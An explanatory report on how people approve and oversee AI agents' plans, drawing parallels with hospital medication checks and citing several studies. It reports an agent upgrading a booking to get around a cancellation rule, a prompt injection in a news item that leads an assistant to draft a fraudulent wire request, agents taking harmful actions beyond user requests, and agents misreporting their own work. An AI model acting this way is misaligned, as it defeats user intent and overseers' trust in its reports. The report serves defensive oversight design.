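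Planning also takes time and can raise costs. Soteria writes a new plan each time the customer replies, so an airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $0.80, compared with $0.32 for the unchecked agent. Median planning time ranged from 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per reply, depending on the model. On the Toolathlon tasks, which needed only one plan, Soteria was cheaper with Opus, at $0.43 compared with $0.97, partly because the agent wasted fewer steps.

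### Plans that follow every rule and are still wrong

Suppose the traveller made both bookings yesterday evening, and the planner puts the wrong booking number in the plan. The agent looks up that booking, confirms that he hasn't flown, finds that he made it 14 hours ago, and cancels it. The plan passes every check because the airline's rules let him cancel either booking. If he had made the booking he wants to keep a month earlier, the 24-hour rule could have blocked the mistake, but only by chance.

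Some of the failures in the experiments may be of this kind. Soteria's agents never broke a rule, even in the tasks they failed. With Claude Opus 4.6, they failed 6 of the 50 airline tasks and 11 of the 114 shop tasks. The study does not show in how many of these failures the agent did the wrong thing and in how many it left the task unfinished.

A developer could supply the missing fact by adding a tool that shows the traveller both bookings and returns the number of the one he picks. A policy rule could then require the number of the cancelled booking to come from that tool, which would make the plan as reliable as the traveller's choice. Soteria's rules can already require a value to come from a particular earlier call.

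The rules can also be wrong. In Soteria, a language model drafts the contracts and policy rules from the airline's or shop's policy and the descriptions of the tools. He and colleagues then went through each policy clause by clause, corrected the drafts and added missing rules. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 98 rules in total. They made further corrections while auditing the results, after seeing how agents behaved on the test tasks. A company writing rules before seeing its customers' tasks would probably leave more gaps.

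Dantas and colleagues call the translation of plain language into formal rules the main bottleneck in this field. They cite a test in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language, producing a valid format 96.1% of the time but the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. GPT-4o is an old model, and planning problems differ from airline policies, so these figures are a poor guide to the error rate in rules that a current model drafts. But software can easily detect a rule in an invalid format, whereas a valid rule with the wrong meaning gives false assurance that the plan is safe.

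The nasal spray alerts in Shanghai failed in a similar way, because the checking program treated a number as the total dose rather than the dose per nostril. Soteria has some protection against such mismatches, since it stops the task if a tool's result contradicts the contract. This would not help if the contract and the tool's result contained the same wrong dose.

An agent can also satisfy a rule in a way that defeats its purpose. In one airline test run without checks, a customer wanted to cancel two reservations, and the agent upgraded one to business class before cancelling it. The airline allows customers to cancel business-class bookings even after 24 hours. He et al. consider the upgrade a workaround that the policy does not permit, although the benchmark gave the agent full credit. Their own formal rule would not necessarily prevent it, because the rule requires an earlier lookup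 to show that the booking was in business class. An agent could upgrade the booking, look it up again, confirm that the customer hadn't flown, and cancel.

A check can miss a harmful action because nobody has written a rule against it. *The Missing Layer* (Kumar and Jha, 2026) describes a hypothetical financial firm whose assistant summarises news and drafts emails to clients. An attacker plants an instruction in a news item, and the assistant drafts an email telling a client to wire money to the attacker's account. A busy manager makes small edits and sends it. The assistant used only the tool it was supposed to use, and a fixed plan to read the news and draft an email would not have stopped the attack.

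Kumar and Jha argue that the firm could have prevented this with a rule that news may inform a summary but not lead to recommendations. That rule would be harder to enforce than they suggest, because software can track whether text from the news went into the email, but it takes judgement to decide whether a sentence amounts to a recommendation.

### Signed purchase mandates

Payment systems are beginning to use a record closer to a signed drug order. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) sets technical rules for purchases that agents make on a person's behalf. The user signs a mandate, a digital record of what the agent may buy and how it may pay. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announced that the company was handing the protocol to an industry standards body and releasing version 0.2.

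*AP2*, a guide to agent standards by the software company Lumar, rated adoption as "early pilots" in July 2026. Card companies are working on the same problem, and EMVCo, which manages the EMV card specifications, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), merchants, card issuers and payment networks do not yet routinely exchange information about what the consumer authorised.

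AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the authorisation in two. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the payment and goes to the companies that handle it. If the user is present, the purchase works as follows:

1. The agent puts together a basket, and the merchant signs a record of it.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to a trusted screen.
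3. The user reviews the purchase on this screen and signs.
4. The merchant and the payment companies check the mandates before they complete the sale.

The trusted screen must run on ordinary code rather than a language model, because AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. The mandates also contain a hash, which is a value computed from the contents of the merchant's record. If anyone changed an item or a price after the user signed, the hash would no longer match. This protects the record better than the basic FHIR standard protects a drug order, because a generic server could still accept a change to the order's quantity.

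The user can also authorise a purchase in advance by signing an open mandate, which sets conditions instead of naming a final basket. For example, the agent may buy a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs a closed mandate for that basket with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies then check the purchase against the user's conditions. AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows. Such a mandate gives the agent much narrower authority than a general permission granted months ago.

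AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks it should buy before the user signs an open mandate. The user confirms this with a fingerprint or similar check. A merchant unsure what the user wants can require the user to return and confirm the details.

After the sale, the merchant and the payment processor issue receipts linked to the mandates. If the user disputes the purchase, these records can show what he approved and what the merchant accepted.

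These signatures protect against execution errors, such as a changed price or an item outside the user's limits, but they protect less against capture errors. The agent works out what the user wants before drafting the mandate, and AP2 doesn't specify how it should do so. If the agent has misunderstood, the main safeguard is the user's own review.

Some wishes are also hard to put into a mandate. One example in AP2's documentation is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can easily check the price, but it can check the location only if someone has defined a type of condition for it, with a method for deciding whether a seat is close enough. Without that condition, the agent could buy seats at the back and still have a valid mandate.

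## Do people catch bad plans when asked to approve them?

People often fail to catch bad plans when asked to approve them. In the main experiment on approving plans, most people trusted the faulty ones. Studies of how people review finished code, records of agents' actions and requests to run single commands had similar results. People do better when they test the detail that is wrong, but they seldom know which detail to test, and they are often confident about work that contains a mistake.

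### Editing a plan before the agent runs it

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people recruited online worked through six everyday tasks with an agent that wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. One group accepted whatever the agent planned and did. A second could edit the plan by adding, deleting, splitting or rewriting steps. A third could not edit the plan but could approve, correct or replace each action, and the fourth could do both. Participants earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan and each correct result.

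The researchers scored every plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant it covered the whole request with all the necessary details. Three of the agent's original plans were flawed and three were perfect. The last two columns of the table come from the group that could not change anything.

| Task | Quality of original plan | Average quality after editing | Participants who trusted the original plan | Agent's success with the original plan |
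|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 2.3 to 2.4 | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair | 3.0 | 2.7 to 2.9 | 90% | 44% |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3 to 4.8 | 94% | 95% |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6 to 4.8 | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6 to 4.7 | 81% | 6% |

Trust was high for every plan, whether the agent nearly always succeeded with it or never did. The clearest failure was a request to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions into one step, but this agent could take only one action per step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. A tutorial had explained the rule, and a button on the screen would split the step, but the agent got the right result for only 10% to 13% of the people who could edit the plan. Software could probably catch a formatting mistake like this more reliably than a person.

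Editing also lowered the average score of each of the three perfect plans. In the alarm task, the agent succeeded for 89% to 95% of participants who could not edit the plan and 75% to 82% of those who could. Editing may do slightly more harm than these results show, because the researchers excluded four people who had each produced more than three low-quality plans.

The researchers counted any trust in an imperfect plan as a mistake, so only 3% to 27% of participants, depending on the task and group, judged the three flawed plans correctly. That standard is a little harsh, since the agent paid the credit card bill correctly 78% of the time despite its flawed plan. The pilot group had also rated the three tasks with flawed plans as riskier than the other three, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of risk from that of plan quality.

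Approving a plan cannot catch mistakes that arise only when the agent carries it out, as the trip to Japan shows. The plan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Participants who could check each action got the right result 22% to 23% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% for the others. They could see the chosen itinerary, which was not in the plan, but more than three quarters of them still ended up with the wrong trip. Across all six tasks, success ranged from 47% to 56% in the four groups, and the differences could be due to chance.

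People who edited plans also found the work more mentally demanding and more frustrating, and they were less confident in the plans. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now a very old model. Current models would make fewer mistakes of this kind, but we cannot tell from the experiment how people would cope with rarer and subtler ones. The bank accounts and bookings were simulated, so a bad plan had almost no consequences for participants. They also had not written the requests, so they could only compare the plan with someone else's instructions, much as a pharmacist compares an order with a patient's record. The traveller, checking a plan for his own request, might catch a capture error that these participants could not have recognised, if the plan includes enough detail for him to tell the bookings apart.

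### Confident approval of faulty code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, looked more closely at how people check an agent's work, using finished code instead of plans. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the supplied tests fail in two, and had a "silent defect", which those tests did not detect, in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

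Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one. The time they took was a better sign of whether they had fixed the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on the rest.

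Most people did check. The researchers sorted the 71 cases by the most useful check that the participant made:

- In 6 cases, the participant ran only the supplied tests.
- In 23, the checks were generic, such as rerunning the example in the instructions or asking the agent to check its own code.
- In 5, the participant tested a particular requirement, but not the one that the code broke.
- In 35, the participant produced evidence of the defect. Five of these people did not realise what it meant, and four understood it but did not manage to fix the code. The other 26 succeeded.
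- In the remaining 2, the participant fixed the code without a targeted test.

One program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal the error. Testing a charge followed by a refund of the same amount would, because the balance should then be zero.

The traveller can make the same kinds of checks on his agent's plan. Asking the agent whether it is sure is a generic check. Confirming that he has not yet flown on the booking is relevant to a cancellation, but it is true of both bookings. To tell them apart, he would have to look at the booking marked for cancellation and notice his seat and connecting flight. The programmers could run the code on an example before accepting it, but he can't test a cancellation without cancelling the flight, unless the developer has built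 a simulation.

The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of their silent defects and the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. People did not check more often in the second round, but they chose better tests and understood the results better. Every participant received this feedback, so practice alone may explain the improvement.

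A visible failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so this is weak evidence at best. If the pattern holds, a few good plans in a row could make a user careless about the next one.

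### Reviewing the plan in place of the work

Some professional developers rely on the plan even after the agent has finished. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. Nearly all used coding agents several times a week.

These developers put a lot of work into plans. They drafted them together with the agent, asked why it had made certain choices, and split large tasks into pieces small enough to test separately. If the agent still misunderstood, a developer might write the most important lines of code and add them to the plan. They put in this effort partly because correcting a design is easier than correcting the code later.

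Several of the developers then used the plan to judge the result. They assumed that the agent had followed it and that a good plan meant good code. One said, "I just look at the plan", and did not care what the agent did in between. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. An approved plan shows what an agent was supposed to do, so using it to review the work is like reading a doctor's order to find out which dose the nurse gave. Agents sometimes depart from their plans, and this kind of review would not show when they had.

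Other developers were stricter, at least for important work. One read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another let the agent work freely on prototypes. Many treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, the assumption that failed in the experiment with silent defects. They also tended to trust the agent most on the subjects they knew least about. One had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

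According to the interviews, an experienced person might approve work without reading it because agents produce more code than anyone has time to study. The interviews do not show how common these habits are or how many faults get through. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made it less risky to skip the reading.

### How often users approve an agent's requests

Many agents also ask for permission before single actions, such as running a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

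A high approval rate alone does not prove that people are careless. Suppose a share *p* of requests is harmful, and users reject a share *d* of the harmful requests and a share *r* of the harmless ones. The approval rate *A* is then:

> A = 1 − p × d − (1 − p) × r

The approval rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer catches harmful requests. If 3% of requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer who rejects only those will approve 97%. If only 0.1% are harmful, a reviewer who misses all of them but rejects 3% of the harmless requests out of personal preference will also approve 97%. Anthropic notes that most requests are probably safe and routine.

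A reviewer can approve nearly everything and still catch bad actions. In a test on 10,000 actions from employees' work, the company's own automatic checker wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions. It also stopped 83% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Pharmacists in the Mayo Clinic study approved about 98% of orders and still found some that needed changing.

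The 39% figure for plans also doesn't show how many harmful plans people catch, because users may reject a plan that lacks detail or because they have changed their minds. It does suggest that they read plans and respond to them. Plans appear less often than permission requests and give users more to disagree with, but Anthropic did not test whether either of these explains the difference.

To measure *d*, someone has to plant harmful requests and count how many people refuse them. Anthropic had a research company do this with 1,053 paid testers. During each tester's coding session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, whereas the automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

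This is much better evidence of careless approval than the 97%. The decline over a session also fits fatigue, although testers who clicked through requests quickly from the start would have been more likely to reach 50. The testers were not working on their own projects and had no files to lose, so they may have paid less attention than they would at work. Anthropic published the result to support a change to its product, which now uses the automatic checker by default for most individual and team subscribers.

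Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. The agent took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic checker. Users chose the mode themselves, perhaps for different kinds of tasks, so the checker may not explain the whole difference.

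Frequent approval requests can also lead people to turn them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed all permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can delete files or change a system's settings. OpenAI's coding agent Codex used to offer a similar choice between frequent approvals and full access. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a third option, in which a separate agent approves or denies actions that would otherwise need the user's permission.

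People can approve fewer steps and still pay attention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without approving individual steps in about 20% of sessions, and gave it more freedom as they gained experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual. These users may be saving their attention for the moments that need it. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

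### What a plan display should show

One of the incidents behind Anthropic's rules closely resembles the flight case. A user wrote "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared computer cluster. The agent looked through the list of jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Asking the user to approve the deletion would help only if the request showed whose job it was, or another detail that let the user recognise it.

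*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of displaying such information in three small studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used the agent's ordinary display, a long list of steps with screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six, the agent estimated the price for a child because it could not find it, and only three of those participants noticed. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed they did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price.

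The second study compared three ways of summarising finished tasks. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to the evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The list took the longest to use. The ranking is uncertain because each type of summary was used with different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A plan mainly describes a process, so people may approve bad plans for the same reason.

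In the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record of the agent's steps, then compared this display with the ordinary one. Participants judged answers, half of which were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time taken when participants recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
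| Average confidence when participants accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy was only two judgements out of 48, and the detailed figures imply that both were about correct answers. Participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so they caught no more errors with the new one, and it made them more confident in the errors they missed. With so few participants, the differences in speed and accuracy could be due to chance, and the statistical evidence for the rise in confidence is only slightly stronger.

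The ticks beside the requirements may have caused some of this false confidence. They were based on the agent's own report, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. A plan display should make clear whether a tick comes from the agent or from an independent check.

On this evidence, a display should list the agent's assumptions and the requirements of the task. Such a list may save time, and participants in the second study sometimes found errors by reading the assumptions, but people have not yet caught more errors with it in a direct comparison. Some evidence also supports a second look when the agent is about to act, with the chosen itinerary or booking on the screen, since this helped with the trip to Japan.

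In hospitals, typing in a patient's details prevented more wrong-patient orders than clicking to confirm them, which supports asking for more than a click. The traveller could similarly be asked to pick the booking he wants to keep, but none of these studies of agents tested such a step. Refusals fell over a long session, which is a reason to ask for approval less often and only for actions that matter. However, the experiment did not compare people who received few requests with people who received many.

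Other features are only proposals so far:

- He, Demartini and Gadiraju suggest showing the action that the agent expects to take beside each step of the plan, so that people can see what their edits will do. They also suggest a trial run in a simulation before the user decides whether to change the plan.
- Dissanayake and colleagues would have the display explain what a passed check establishes and highlight the requirements that nobody has tested.
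- Dhanorkar and colleagues propose that the agent suggest how to divide a task, with a preview of what each part would do and cost.
- Some participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study wanted to correct an assumption on the screen and have the agent redo the work accordingly.

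## What goes wrong after approval?

A patient can come to harm even when the order is correct and a pharmacist has approved it. The nurse may give the drug to the wrong patient, give the wrong amount or miss the dose. The patient's condition may change after the pharmacist's check, or the doctor may stop the drug without the pharmacy finding out. An agent with an approved plan can also skip a step, add one, or carry on after the facts have changed.

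### Scanning at the bedside

Staff seldom catch errors at this stage. In Wang's study of children, they intercepted none of the potentially harmful ones. Hospitals have tried to add a check by putting bar codes on drug packages and patients' wristbands. The nurse scans both, and software compares them with the order. If the patient, drug, dose or time does not match, the software alerts the nurse, who either corrects the mistake or overrides the alert and gives a reason.

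*Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (2010) reports on 14,041 doses that observers watched nurses give at a teaching hospital, on units with and without bar codes. Excluding doses given early or late, nurses made errors with 11.5% of doses without bar codes and 6.8% with them. Errors that could have injured a patient fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. Timing errors fell by 27%, but potentially harmful ones did not change significantly. The transcription error rate was 6.1% without bar codes and zero with them.

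After nurses began using bar codes, potentially harmful errors fell by about half, slightly more than errors overall, but nurses still made an error with about one dose in fifteen. In several studies of order entry, by contrast, harmless errors fell most. The bar-code study was a before-and-after study, and two clinicians judged which errors might have caused harm; it did not count injuries.

The scan cannot correct the order, so the "daily" methotrexate order would pass every morning. Even a correct weekly order can become dangerous if the patient's kidneys, which clear methotrexate from the body, begin to fail between doses. The next dose could then poison the patient although every bar code matches. Someone has to notice the laboratory result and stop the drug.

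The benefit also depends on nurses scanning as the designers intended. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied five American hospitals and found 15 kinds of workaround, with 31 probable causes. In one month at four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of the drugs they charted. For about three quarters of these overrides, the recorded reason was only that the bar code would not scan. Most of those patients may well have received the right drug, but no scan had confirmed it.

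Other workarounds would not appear in the override log. Some nurses stuck copies of patients' bar codes on doorframes, carts or their own belts and scanned those. The software would find a match whichever patient was in the bed. A nurse giving four tablets might scan one package four times, so the software would not detect a different drug in another package.

Nurses often had practical reasons. Patients had chewed or soaked their wristbands, computer carts did not fit into rooms, and batteries died. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes similar problems on children's wards, where faulty printers delayed new wristbands and spilled liquid medicine made labels illegible.

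Workarounds can be more common than correct use. Van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues observed 5,793 administrations in Dutch hospitals and saw workarounds in 66% of them (*Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*, 2018). The odds of an error were about three times as high with a workaround. This does not prove that skipping the scan caused the errors, because a rushed nurse may both skip scans and forget drugs. Missed doses made up 78% of the errors, and a nurse who forgets to give a drug also doesn't scan it.

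### Stopped drugs that pharmacies still dispense

A doctor who stops a drug has to reach everyone who might still supply or give it. At one of the hospitals Koppel's team studied, a risk analysis found that nurses might give the next dose without checking whether the doctor had changed or stopped the order.

The gap is wider outside hospital, where the clinic and the pharmacy often use separate software. When a doctor stops a drug in the patient's record, the pharmacy may not find out, so the old prescription remains valid there. Becker's Hospital Review describes a 69-year-old woman who was hospitalized because her pharmacy kept dispensing a drug her doctor had stopped.

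An electronic message called CancelRx can close this gap by telling the pharmacy's software to cancel the prescription. Pitts, Olson and colleagues (2023), in *Pharmacy e-Prescription Dispensing Before and After CancelRx Implementation*, followed 53,298 prescriptions that doctors had stopped, all at one health system's pharmacies. Before CancelRx, the pharmacies sold 8.0% of these drugs within six months of the doctor stopping them, and afterwards they sold 1.4%. The drop was immediate and lasted, and there was no significant week-to-week trend that might have explained it. The researchers counted sales rather than injuries.

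About 14% of stopped prescriptions still produced no cancellation message after the change. At another health system, in Wisconsin, the share of discontinued drugs that staff successfully cancelled rose from 34% to 93% with the same tool, according to Ginder-Vogel (2021). In a pilot study, Pitts, Yang and Woodroof (2022) found that pharmacies stopped selling patients drugs that their prescribers had discontinued, but that the tool also cancelled some prescriptions by mistake.

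Changing a dose is harder than stopping a drug, because the old prescription has to end as the new one begins. Pitts, Thomas and colleagues (2025) tried five ways of recording a change in a test version of the software (*Ambulatory Medication Change Workflows' Effect on Communication to Pharmacies*). With the default settings, only the "change" button sent a message to cancel the old prescription to both the health system's own pharmacies and outside ones in a single step. Recording that the patient was "taking differently" sent no message to any pharmacy. Some of the other methods could leave one prescription at the health system's pharmacy and a different one at an outside pharmacy.

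An agent system needs a similar link between the user's decision and the software that acts on it. If the traveller withdraws his approval, the software has to receive that message before it sends the cancellation to the airline. It is safest for the software to confirm, just before each call, that the plan is still in force. Approving a revised plan should automatically withdraw the old one, including any copies that other agents are working from.

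### Do agents carry out the steps they declare?

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. None of them is among the most capable now available. The tasks came from four benchmarks: ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks; Mind2Web and WebArena, which involve using websites; and SWE-bench Verified, which involves fixing bugs in real software.

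In the main test, the agent wrote a plan and then had the plan's text in front of it while it chose its actions one at a time. Nothing forced it to follow the plan. Afterwards, a program removed any steps that did not describe an action and looked for an action matching each of the others. If *t*(*s*) is the moment when the agent took the action matching step *s*, a plan with *n* steps passed only if every step had a match and:

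> t(s₁) < t(s₂) < … < t(sₙ)

The agent could take other actions between the planned steps. An agent that carried out every step and also forwarded the traveller's emails to a stranger would therefore pass the test, while one that skipped an unnecessary lookup would fail. The test measures whether agents carry out their planned steps, not whether they act safely.

The table gives the share of runs that passed, as a range across the three models.

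| Benchmark | All plans | Plans of 4–5 steps | Plans of 6–7 steps | Plans of 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22% to 45% for the first three benchmarks, but Gemma-4-26B passed in only 12% of its runs on SWE-bench Verified. Some figures for the longest plans are based on few runs.

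Longer plans fail more often partly because one missed step fails the whole plan. An agent that carries out each step in its proper place 80% of the time would complete 41% of four-step plans and 21% of seven-step plans. DeepSeek-V4's results on ALFWorld fit this pattern, falling from 37% for plans of four or five steps to 21% for plans of six or seven. The other two models fell further, to 10% and 5%, so they probably also did worse on each step of the longer plans, perhaps because the tasks were harder.

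It is also hard to judge whether an agent followed its plan. Two people who reviewed 100 ALFWorld runs had an agreement score of only 0.35 out of 1. The program agreed with each of them about as well, at 0.31 and 0.34. The percentages in the table are therefore rough, though the fall with length is large enough that it is probably real.

### What enforcing the plan adds

Oota's team also built four executors, programs that control the order of the agent's work so that it cannot depart from the plan's structure. One follows a fixed plan to the end. Another revises the remaining steps after each result. A "hierarchical" executor divides the task into smaller goals and assigns them to separate workers, and a "search" executor carries out several complete plans and keeps the best result.

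On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4's success rate was 0.48 with the plan supplied only as text and 0.92 with the best of these executors. On SWE-bench Verified, the rates were 0.36 and 0.44. But these gains overstate what a user would get from an agent that had to follow an approved plan. The 0.92 comes from the search executor, and an agent can't try three ways of cancelling a flight and keep the best outcome. The 0.44 comes from the hierarchical executor. When the model had to choose the type of plan itself, its success rate was 0.72 on ALFWorld and about 0.42 on SWE-bench Verified.

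The fixed plan is the closest match to carrying out an approved plan exactly. The next table shows the share of tasks DeepSeek-V4 completed.

| Benchmark | Plan supplied only as text | Fixed plan, enforced | Plan revised after each step | Best of the four executors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 48% | 56% | 63% | 92% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 36% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| WebArena | 47% | 37% | 39% | 58% |
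| Mind2Web | 4% | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Enforcing a fixed plan helped somewhat on ALFWorld and hardly at all on SWE-bench Verified. On WebArena, the agent did worse than when it could ignore the plan. The effect also depends on the model. Gemma-4-26B went from 15% to 52% on ALFWorld with a fixed plan, perhaps because a weaker model needs more structure.

An agent held to its plan can also fail to finish it. On ALFWorld, agents with fixed plans completed every step in only 54% to 73% of tasks before reaching their limit on actions. Stopping partway could be worse than never starting. If the traveller's plan were to cancel one flight and then book another, an agent that stopped after the cancellation would leave him without a seat.

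A good plan does not guarantee a good result. Another language model rated DeepSeek-V4's ALFWorld plans at 2.84 out of 3 on average, but the agent completed only 48% of the tasks when given the plan as text. Ratings of individual plans hardly predicted which tasks the agent would complete.

### When the agent should depart from the plan

Some departures from a plan are useful. DeepSeek-V4 kept to its plan in 27% of ALFWorld runs but completed 48% of the tasks. If both figures cover the same runs, the agent succeeded without keeping to its plan in at least a fifth of them. On WebArena, it kept to its plan in 68% of runs and completed 47% of the tasks, so on the same assumption it followed the plan and failed in at least a fifth of runs.

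Suppose the traveller approves a plan to cancel one booking and keep the other. Before the agent acts, the airline withdraws the flight he wanted to keep. The approved cancellation would leave him with no flight. A runtime monitor that compared only booking numbers would allow the cancellation, because the number would still match the plan.

Developers can have the agent respond to a change like this in three ways:

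- It can stop and report what it found. This is the right choice when nobody can undo the next action and a fact behind the approval no longer holds, as with the withdrawn flight. Stopping is only safe if the agent has not already done half of something, so a plan should put the steps that only gather information first and say where the agent can safely pause.
- It can write a new plan and ask for fresh approval. The traveller might now want to keep the booking he had meant to cancel. The request should show him what has changed and why, because someone who sees the whole plan again may assume that it is the one he approved before.
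- It can continue within limits that the user approved in advance. If the airline's website returns an error, the agent could try again twice. If the airline charges a fee, it could pay up to an agreed amount. The limits should not allow it to switch to a different booking.

If the agent asked for approval after every surprise, people would again click through the requests, as they did in Anthropic's test. Limits set in advance reduce the number of requests, but the user has to foresee what might change. An attacker could also exploit the limits by planting text on a web page that gets the agent to use the whole allowance.

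Drug orders can also contain limits of this kind, such as conditions the nurse should check before giving a dose. In one system that Koppel and colleagues studied, nurses had to click an icon to see such instructions, and the icon looked the same whether or not there was anything new to read, so nurses missed updates. For an agent, software should check the limits at each call instead of relying on the model to check them.

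Oota's experiment does not show which of these responses is safest. The executor that revised its plan did so without asking anyone, and the researchers measured completed tasks rather than harmful actions.

### Agents that misdescribe what they did

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. They defined 23 categories of "delegation failure", in which an agent handles a task in a way the user did not expect. A language model then found 6,623 reports of such failures in the posts. The table shows the categories most relevant to plans.

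| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the approved or expected course | 11.5% |
| Misreported its own actions | 10.3% |
| Did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential action without asking | 4.2% |
| Asked for permission unnecessarily | 1.2% |
| Kept to a plan that events had overtaken | 0.5% |

These are shares of complaints, so they do not show how often agents fail. The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users, and a failure's rank on Reddit was unrelated to how many of these users had experienced it. Most of the posts describing failures came from coding communities. The last row may be small because users seldom notice the problem. The same problem is well known in aviation, where researchers call it "plan continuation error".

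Users in the survey thought the most serious failures were also the hardest to notice, and they included misreported actions among these. In one post, a user discovered that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so. A person who reads only the agent's summary cannot detect this. The model generates the summary, as it did the plan, and may describe the planned steps as completed whether or not the tools confirmed them.

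Hospital charts have the same weakness when the person who gives the drug also charts it. Koppel and colleagues found that nurses sometimes charted a dose as given before the patient had swallowed it, partly because the software prompted them to chart right after the scan. They also charted a full dose after giving only part of one, because recording the true amount took extra steps. In both cases the chart matched the order, so a reviewer would have concluded that the patient had received the drug as ordered.

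The record of an agent's actions should come from the software that runs its tools. For each tool call, this software can store the time, the exact inputs and the tool's response in a file that the agent cannot edit. The agent's summary is still useful for explaining its choices, but each statement about what it did should link to an entry in this record.

A reviewer or a program then has to compare the record with the plan. Checking that every call belongs to the plan, as Soteria's runtime monitor does in strict mode, would reveal the forwarded emails. Checking that every planned step has a call, as Oota's team did with a program, would reveal the file that the agent never updated. This second check has to start from the plan because a log of actions contains no entry for something the agent forgot, just as a log of scans contains none for a missed dose.

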